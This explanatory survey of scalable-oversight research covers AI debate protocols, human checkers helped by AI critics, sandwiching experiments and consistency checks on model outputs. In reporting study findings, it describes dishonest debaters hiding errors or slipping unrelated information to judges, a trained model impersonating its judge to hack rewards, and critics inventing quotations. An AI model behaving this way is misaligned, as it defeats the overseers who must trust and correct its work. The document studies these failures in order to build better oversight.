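Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can settle every question in PSPACE with a judge who needs only a moderate amount of time. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that this result still holds when the computation consults an oracle. But the result assumes optimal play, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out.

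A board game with a limit on the number of moves shows how much debate depends on both sides playing perfectly. Suppose two systems disagree about whether the first player can force a win. They can settle it by playing the game, and the judge only has to know the rules and look at the final position. If both play perfectly, the winner is right. If either makes mistakes, the result may show only which of them played better. For example, a chess program that wins a game with White hasn't shown that White can always force a win.

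The 2018 result allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount, even against an opponent with far more, but these protocols cover a narrower range of problems.

The theory also assumes that the judge's last decision is correct. In the ledger example, the system with the false total chooses how to divide it, so it can put the error in any entry. If it has learned that the judge tends to misread a handwritten 6 as a 7, it will put the error in an entry with a 6. Narrowing the dispute to a single point makes the judge's work easier, but it also lets one mistake by her decide the debate.

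### Flaws that nobody can find

The opponent in the ledger example knew which half was wrong, but a real opponent may know only that the total is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges, in which they fixed several problems. One was that a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning only after seeing which one helped. They solved this by letting the opponent cross-examine the debater about the intended meaning.

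Barnes and Christiano had no fix for a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, according to the summary in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*.

Suppose one system claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Its opponent knows this is false, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. The first system then divides the possible factors into two groups and claims that neither group contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to find a factor to know which. Nobody has published a practical method for doing that with a well-chosen number of this size. The first system may not know which group contains a factor either.

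In this case the judge could run the quick test herself. In most disputes no such test exists, and she hears one side present a long argument and the other insist that it must be wrong somewhere. If she accepts arguments in which nobody can find a flaw, dishonest debaters will win with obfuscated ones, but if she rejects them, honest debaters will lose whenever a true claim takes a long argument to support. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the dishonest side needs little computation, while the honest side faces a problem that may be too hard to solve.

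Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*. The prover divides its claim into parts, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to name the false one. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Suppose the prover divides the possible factors into 1,000 groups and claims that none contains a factor. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 99.9%. The prover doesn't know where the factors are, so it can't show which estimates are wrong, and it no longer wins just because nobody can find the flaw.

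This protection requires that the conclusion not depend on very small differences in the estimates. Suppose an honest prover has a valid argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being right. At 99.99% per step, that rises to 90%. The honest prover can win only by showing that an estimate is wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small an error for a human judge to detect.

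The guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the estimates barely affect the conclusion. An argument is stable, for example, if it rests on five independent lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough. If each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000, and lowering each estimate to 89% raises that chance only to 1.6 in 100,000. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and an honest debater may still lose on those that don't.

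*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Its guarantee is stronger because the honest strategy is the best one whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that the protocol is as efficient as possible for each problem without further assumptions about how people make the judgements it relies on.

### One prover without a memory

Debate needs one of the two systems to argue for the truth, but Guan and colleagues point out that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted. Two debaters may also share a misconception, in which case neither will challenge it.

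Recent work removes the second system for problems in which a few wrong judgements can't change the answer. One example is deciding whether most of a million letters from customers complain about late delivery. If only 30% do, a prover that claims "most" has to misclassify at least 20% of the letters, and a verifier who reads 20 letters at random will find a misclassified one about 99% of the time. The ledger is not such a problem, because one wrong entry changes the total.

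The prover has to fix its million classifications before the verifier chooses her sample. Otherwise, it could correctly classify only the letters she asks about. Existing methods use cryptography to stop a prover from changing its answers. Guan and colleagues instead save a copy of the model's state once it has classified all the letters. The verifier asks about one letter, restores the saved copy and asks about another. The restored model has no record of the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them.

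They tried this with a simple classifier of handwritten digits in place of the human judge. The largest computation they tested consulted the classifier 67 million times, while the verifier consulted it a median of about 76 times. Verification was faster than repeating the work only for computations that consulted the classifier more than about seven million times. For the largest, it took an eighth of the time.

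The guarantee fails if the prover can write notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore, so it would not apply to an AI agent that keeps files or sends messages. It also assumes that the judgements are correct, since the verifier checks only that the answer follows from them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) mentions that one prover is also enough when the oracle behaves like a simple formula, because the verifier can then ask about in-between values, as she did at *x* = 7.

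### True statements that mislead

A debate can end with the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose two systems debate whether a bridge is safe, and it is. The system arguing for safety has hundreds of true facts to choose from, and it could win with the ones that make a particular contractor look good. The judge decides correctly about the bridge, but may then give the contractor work it doesn't deserve.

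Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this possibility in one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' earlier protocols. One debater estimates a probability at each step, and its opponent can object if an estimate is too far off. The judge must tolerate small errors because she can measure probabilities only approximately. A debater can therefore shift every estimate slightly up or down to convey something unrelated to the question without losing the debate.

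Each round may convey very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also check for errors that persist in one direction over many rounds. This restricts the method they studied but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't rule out other methods. Their mathematics measures how much information the debate reveals, not whether a person would notice or act on it.

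### A judge who makes mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop the assumption that the judge is always right. In their model, a person questions one language model about a fixed claim and carries out a check in each round. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly. At worst, a false claim passes every check that she gets wrong, so it survives a round with a probability of at most

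1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.9, this comes to 0.55. A false claim then survives 20 independent rounds with a probability of 0.55²⁰, or about six in a million. But the judge's mistakes can also make true claims fail. If half of her mistakes would do so, a true claim wrongly fails in 5% of rounds. If it had to pass all 20 rounds, she would reject it 64% of the time.

She can avoid this by accepting claims that pass at least 17 of the 20 rounds and rejecting the rest. She will then accept a false claim about 0.5% of the time and reject a true one about 1.6% of the time.

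Zhang and colleagues set their threshold on the evidence instead. She still rejects the claim if it fails one check, but each pass adds evidence, and she accepts the claim as soon as she has enough. If a false claim has a 0.55 chance of passing each check, she needs six passes to keep the risk of accepting it below 5%. She then rejects a true claim 26% of the time. Allowing a few failures works better in this example, but the calculation assumes that the rounds are independent.

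The rounds aren't independent if a judge repeats the same misunderstanding. Suppose one judge in 20 misunderstands a technical term, and so passes a certain false claim in every round. About 5% of judges will accept the claim, whether they carry out 20 rounds or 200. Zhang and colleagues' theorems don't require independence, but they require *c* to hold in every round, whatever happened before and however the model answers. The judge who misunderstands the term fails this condition because she never carries out the check correctly, and an average success rate over many people wouldn't reveal her failure.

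A check also needs a reasonable chance of finding the error. Zhang and colleagues consider an organiser who checks a conference schedule by repeatedly testing one of its 100 requirements, chosen at random each time. If she carries out 90% of these tests correctly, she needs more than 300 of them before the risk of accepting a schedule with a conflict falls to 5%. An honest opponent in a debate could point to the conflict.

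Splitting the work into small checks can help when one large check is too demanding. Zhang and colleagues compare a person who multiplies two matrices directly with one who spends the same effort on five rounds of Freivalds's random test. Under their assumed error rates, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% for direct multiplication and 3.3% for the five tests. The advantage depends on those assumptions. If the assumed mental load of direct multiplication is halved, its limit falls to about 3.4%, and it also rejects fewer correct products. They didn't test people, so the error rates of real judges are still unknown.

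### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information the judge lacked. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story the judge couldn't read, using short quotations from it as evidence. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models judging the debates 76%, up from 60% and 48% without help.

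Some of this gain came from the quotations, which gave the judge information she couldn't otherwise get. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges and gave them the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Consultancy with an assigned answer is also an easy method to beat, since the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. People who ask a model for advice don't usually require that. In an *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for the answer it believes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human judges in which none of the methods tested did better overall than open consultancy. It also reports finding no published case of any oversight method beating open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the adviser.

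In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported on 507 judgements by non-experts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

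Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancies with an assigned answer, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce. The comparison favours debate, but 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements. The percentages match a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. If reading the debate had made everyone guess, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. Part of the gain may therefore have come from unsettling false beliefs rather than showing people which statement was true.

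Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit extended to a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the rise was not statistically significant. The best result came from combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

### Experiments with weaker models as judges

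Carro and colleagues found no consistent gain when language models judged the same debates. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could have been due to chance. When several copies of one model discussed a debate, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than mistaken minorities corrected theirs. Adding judges did not significantly improve the groups' accuracy.

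In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what separates successes from failures. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a critic, free to say what it believed, agreed or disagreed. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was right. Elasky and colleagues compared this with open consultancy, using a score out of 100 that weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones equally.

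| Debating model | Judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, within chance |

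In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. These judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after the critic had spoken. Later rounds made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, but a designer could test for both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a debate.

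In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a judge that worked on one set of questions failed on a harder set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any change. On 513 questions from a harder test, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a reason to trust an answer. These results don't contradict the paper's theorems, because Haiku did not follow the checking procedure in them.

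In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested how well weaker models oversee stronger ones as the gap in ability grows. They rated the models the way chess players are rated and used four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for malicious code and a simulated war game. An overseer rated 400 points lower succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other games. A chess player with that disadvantage would score about 9%. Elasky and colleagues note that every method's success rate fell as the stronger system improved.

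### Training with a debate

Debate could also provide the reward when a designer trains a model on tasks without an answer key. The model would then adapt to the judge's weaknesses over many rounds of training, which a single debate doesn't test. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers correct. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

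When the model trained without an opponent, it soon learned to exploit the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's ability to recognise right answers stayed about the same, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

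That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the two. How long the peak lasts matters more than its height, because a designer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critics didn't become honest, though. The researchers had instructed some of them to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured objections, and late in training the critics rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the judge was weaker still, critics invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first side reply made the judge more accurate, but the replies also became more aggressive.

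Debate also failed in early trials until the researchers limited how much a critic could write. Without a limit, critics won almost every debate by writing longer and longer objections, which the judge tended to believe. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a critic may need more than that to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce critics that exploit the judge unless designers restrict them in a similar way.

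## Human checkers helped by AI

A person can also judge a system's work with the help of a single AI instead of two debaters. The AI might point out possible faults, gather evidence for her to read, or take over the cases it judges better than she does. Its help doesn't always make her more accurate, because she has to judge the help as well as the work.

### When help raises accuracy

Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time and an assistant who is right 90% of the time judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. If she always accepts the assistant's verdict, she is right in 900 cases and her own skill adds nothing. If she replaces its verdict with her own in 200 cases chosen at random, she is right in only 880.

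To get more than 900 right, she has to be able to tell which of the assistant's verdicts are wrong. They disagree in 260 cases, and the assistant is right in 180 of them and she is right in the other 80. If she overrides the assistant in 40 of the 80 cases where she is right and 18 of the 180 where it is right, she gets 922 right. If she wrongly overrides it in 45 cases instead of 18, she gets 895, fewer than if she had deferred every time.

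If she always knew when to override the assistant, she could get 980 cases right. Shared errors lower that maximum. If she and the assistant were both wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, she could get at most 940 right.

Researchers call accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting correct advice *under-reliance*. Both occurred in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI answered questions together. People missed 3.9% of their opportunities by trusting the AI too little, and the AI misled them in 1.7%.

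### Sandwiching

To find out whether a method helps, researchers need to know the right answers while the people using the method don't. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design for this in 2021, called *sandwiching* because the model knows more than the non-experts in the experiment but less than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors would judge whether they had succeeded.

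In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic, using published answer keys instead of the experts. Participants chatted with a model about specialised exam questions, or about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
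| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants did well by cross-examining the model. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Others asked for quotations they could look up in the story. But on the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. Of the exam answers in which the group was most confident, at 99%, only 81% were right.

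The results come from four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who did far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. A checker working on a problem nobody has solved would not have that feedback.

### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task on which the AI was already better than most people. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference answers. An AI that searched the web, selected quotations and reasoned about them was right 87.7% of the time, while the 475 people recruited for the first experiment averaged 75.1%.

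Jain and colleagues first divided the sentences by the AI's confidence, which they measured by running the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and recording how often it gave its most common verdict. When that share was 62% or less, a majority vote among people decided instead. This sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. That difference of about 30 sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

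They then tested whether the AI's output could help people with the sentences that were hard for the AI. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of that output or none of it.

| Help shown | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
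| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained the most when it was right, but lost most of that gain by following it when it was wrong. People also over-relied on the AI when its confidence was added to the reasoning and verdict, or when they saw only the verdict and a confidence score, even though the display warned them that the AI could be wrong. In a further test, offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay for accurate work didn't reduce over-reliance. Another group, which read opposing arguments as in a one-round debate, didn't over-rely on the AI but was right only 65% of the time.

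Quotations may have worked best because they can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. When 264 people judged the hard sentences with this help and the researchers took a majority vote, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%.

Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full display with confidence scores lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74% to 70%. The comparison between 67% and 73% is better evidence that showing quotations helps, because those groups worked over the same period and shared no members. However, it may apply only to people with little practice.

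A recommendation can still help if people can check it quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for courts that rule on debt claims when the debtor doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average 55 pages. In an audit of 188 claims the court had granted, 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused them. The assistant recommends a decision on each requirement and highlights the passage in the file that supports it. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest for requirements that took the most searching, which suggests that finding the passage was the hard part.

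Prompting people to think harder has had less effect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people question an AI's plan before accepting it. No kind of prompt made people significantly more accurate at judging whether the AI's work contained errors than having no prompt, though one kind did better than another.

### How much people still add

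Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether dividing cases by confidence works more widely in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialised knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. Dividing the questions between them raised accuracy only to 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI gave alone.

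People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect division of questions between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. The method found few of those questions because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the fact-checking task, the AI's confidence had been a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, above the AI's 37.7% by less than one question out of the 122 tested. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI answered correctly. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those and by 5.3 points on the ones the AI got wrong, though the smaller rise could have been due to chance.

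Another method split each question into parts and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but it did not help people detect deception, which is the kind of checking that matters most when nobody trusts the system. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the parts dealt with the subject of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

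### Critics that invent faults

An AI *critic* lists possible faults in a piece of work, and a person decides which are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which reviews computer programs. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle faults into programs written by ChatGPT, so that they knew at least one fault a good critique should mention. They then trained CriticGPT on people's ratings of critiques. It found more of the inserted faults than human reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

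The critic also invented more faults than the reviewers did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real fault, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the critic to write longer or shorter lists, but didn't know which balance would be best for training. People who started from the critic's list produced critiques about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer invented faults. They mainly filtered the list, often deleting the critic's comments and less often adding their own.

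Filtering the critic's reports gets harder as the system under review improves, because a growing share of them are false alarms. A reviewer who has dismissed several in a row may dismiss a real fault too.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people who looked again with its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic clearly helped to find overlooked faults, but the comparison exaggerates how much its critiques helped people see them, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general.

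A critic can also be right that an answer is wrong but give the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five sets of long solutions in subjects including medicine, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had either confirmed that each solution was correct or identified its errors. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best of the models tested, all released by mid-2025, identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions.

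The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons, so a checker who looked only at the verdict would pass them all. The best model explained the flaw in 40% of them, and a single human expert in 26%. Another model, Claude, graded each explanation against the experts', so some scores may reflect its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest using the sets for sandwiching without people, with a weak model as the checker, a stronger one as the system and the experts' notes as the answer key.

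A critic can be right in most of its judgements and still miss most errors. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to judge its own solutions to mathematics problems. After learning from examples, the model accepted 98.8% of its right answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Since about 71% of the answers were right, roughly 73% of its judgements were correct. Rewarding it for accurate critiques as well as right answers raised the share of wrong answers it caught from 21.2% to 42.6%. It then rejected 21% of all answers, which implies it also rejected about one right answer in eight.

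An unreliable critic can still help decide which of an AI's answers people should check. In *ACT as Human* (2025), AI critics chose which of an AI's labels people would recheck. On about 50,000 images, people rechecked 4,866 labels that were already right when the labels were chosen at random. That number fell to 2,805 when the model criticised its own labels, and to 2,692 with the best critic from a different model. Using a different model helped only a little more, as one would expect if both models found the same images difficult.

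Acting on a weak critic's advice without checking it can be worse than having no critic. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) found this in automated searches for good machine-learning models, where a small critic used the most computing power and led to the worst results. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) avoids the problem by training a stronger model only on critiques that are relevant and lead it to a correct revised answer. Filtering critiques this way requires known correct answers, which a designer may not have for the work she most wants to check.

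### People as the source of what is wanted

These results suggest that AI would gradually make people unnecessary if they could contribute only skill at finding errors. Jain and colleagues argue that people also know their own preferences, and are by definition more accurate about them than any AI. In an online exchange with Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a commenter called Charlie objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers, so their responses can't all be accurate.

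Bridgers replied that an individual answer can be mistaken, but something counts as a human value only if people hold it. She proposed that carefully chosen people discuss questions about how an AI should behave. The AI would draft rules from their answers, and the people would then criticise the draft. Charlie answered that a committee is a physical system, and a capable enough AI could predict its conclusions. If the prediction were accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without consulting people.

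Both arguments can be right, because checking predictions takes far less work than making every decision. If an AI correctly predicts the committee's verdict in 300 randomly chosen cases, the committee can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below 1%. Those 300 cases are enough whether the AI goes on to decide 10,000 cases or ten million. The committee would have to repeat the check as people's values changed, and the result wouldn't cover new kinds of case, or an AI that behaved differently when it recognised a check.

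Charlie's first objection is harder to answer. The committee's verdict may depend on the order in which it hears the arguments. Even if an AI could perfectly predict the verdict for each order, someone would still have to decide which order, if any, shows what people want.

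## Checking when nobody knows the right answer

People usually check a system's work against something, such as an answer key or their own judgement. Machinists in the early nineteenth century had no such reference when they tried to make flat metal surfaces. A workshop can test a plate by laying it against another that is known to be flat, but somebody had to make the first flat plate.

### Three metal plates

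The English engineer Joseph Whitworth made flat plates without a known flat one to check them against, by comparing three plates with each other. In his own account, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, he coated one plate with colouring matter and rubbed another over it. The colour marked the high spots, which he scraped down until the two plates touched everywhere. They still might not be flat, because a bulge in one plate can fit a hollow in the other. Whitworth added a third plate and kept adjusting until every pair matched. According to Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, he was following Henry Maudslay, in whose workshop he had once worked.

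Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the heights of the three plates at some point, measured from a perfectly flat plane. If the first two plates fit, a high point on one meets an equally low point on the other, so *A* = −*B*. If the second and third fit, *B* = −*C*, so *A* = *C*. But the first and third also fit, so *A* = −*C*. This means *C* = −*C*, which is true only if *C* is zero. *A* and *B* are then zero too, so all three plates are flat at that point.

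This proof assumes that each point on one plate meets the same point on the other. But a machinist has to turn one plate over to bring the two faces together, as in closing a book, so the left edge of one meets the right edge of the other. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, a hobbyist's page, describes a case where all three plates have the same saddle shape, with two opposite corners high and the other two low. Turning one over puts its high corners against the other's low ones, so every pair fits even though no plate is flat. Rotating one plate by 90 degrees brings high corners against high corners and exposes the error.

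Some plates that aren't flat can also pass both tests, contrary to the page's conclusion. A ripple with four high places around the plate looks the same after a quarter turn, so three plates that share it will fit in both positions. An eighth of a turn exposes that ripple but not one with eight high places. Ai and Wyant (1993), in *Absolute testing of flats by using even and odd functions*, worked out the general pattern for optical flats, which they compared using light. Each halving of the angle recovers half of the part of such errors that is still unknown. They stopped at 45 degrees because smaller turns could add measurement errors.

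Comparing answers exposes errors only when the answers conflict, so errors that produce consistent answers go undetected until somebody thinks of a comparison that produces a conflict.

### Contradictions in an AI system's answers

A checker who doesn't know the right answers can still find errors in an AI system's answers if she knows how the right answers must be related. For example, a team can't win a tournament without getting past the group stage, so a system that gives the team a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past that stage. If the system gives a lower figure, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the checker can't tell which.

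Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried this on chess, forecasting and legal decisions. The main chess program they tested was Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers compared pairs of positions that should have the same score, such as the positions before and after a player makes the only legal move.

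| Change to the position | Positions tested | Score changed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected (no pawns or castling) | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Program's own recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell only by a factor of three to seven. A search program designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did.

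Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting by asking each for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't. The two should add up to 100%. The total was off by more than 20 percentage points on 53% of the questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and 11% for GPT-4. A harder check used two events and compared two ways of calculating the probability that both would happen. GPT-4 failed 59% of those, only slightly fewer than GPT-3.5-turbo. But the paper's measure takes a square root for this check, so a gap of just 4 percentage points counted as a failure. Comparing GPT-4's 11% and 59% failure rates doesn't show how much worse it was at the harder task.

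In one legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then judged each suspect again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. One of those two decisions must be wrong, and we can tell without knowing whether the suspect deserved bail. In another test, a smaller model predicted whether courts would find human rights violations. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact that most influenced the decision reversed half of its "no violation" decisions.

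Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe built to return probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model. They asked each model for the probability that a label applied to a text and the probability that it did not, which should add up to 100%. Across 480 such pairs, Jev's totals were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Qwen's were off by 12.2 points when it wrote out its probabilities, and by 29.3 when the researchers calculated them from the chances of its next word being "yes" or "no". With the second method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs.

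Exactly one of three labels applied, but Jev's probabilities for them added up to 114% on average instead of 100%. A business that asked about each label separately and acted whenever a probability passed some threshold would therefore act too often. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 passed the negation test almost perfectly, so not all language models fail it.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money however events turn out. The size of the guaranteed loss is a common measure for different kinds of contradiction. If a forecaster says there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, she should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. She pays $1.20 for the two and is certain to get back only $1. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest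 guaranteed profit available from betting against language models' forecasts about stock returns. The profit was larger when the events had richer logical connections, and adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase it tenfold.

### What consistency fails to show

A forecaster can pass the negation test without knowing anything by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Consistency may still be a useful sign of accuracy if the forecasters that contradict themselves least also tend to be right most often. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using events whose outcomes they knew but the models didn't. They compared how much each forecaster contradicted itself with its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the actual outcomes.

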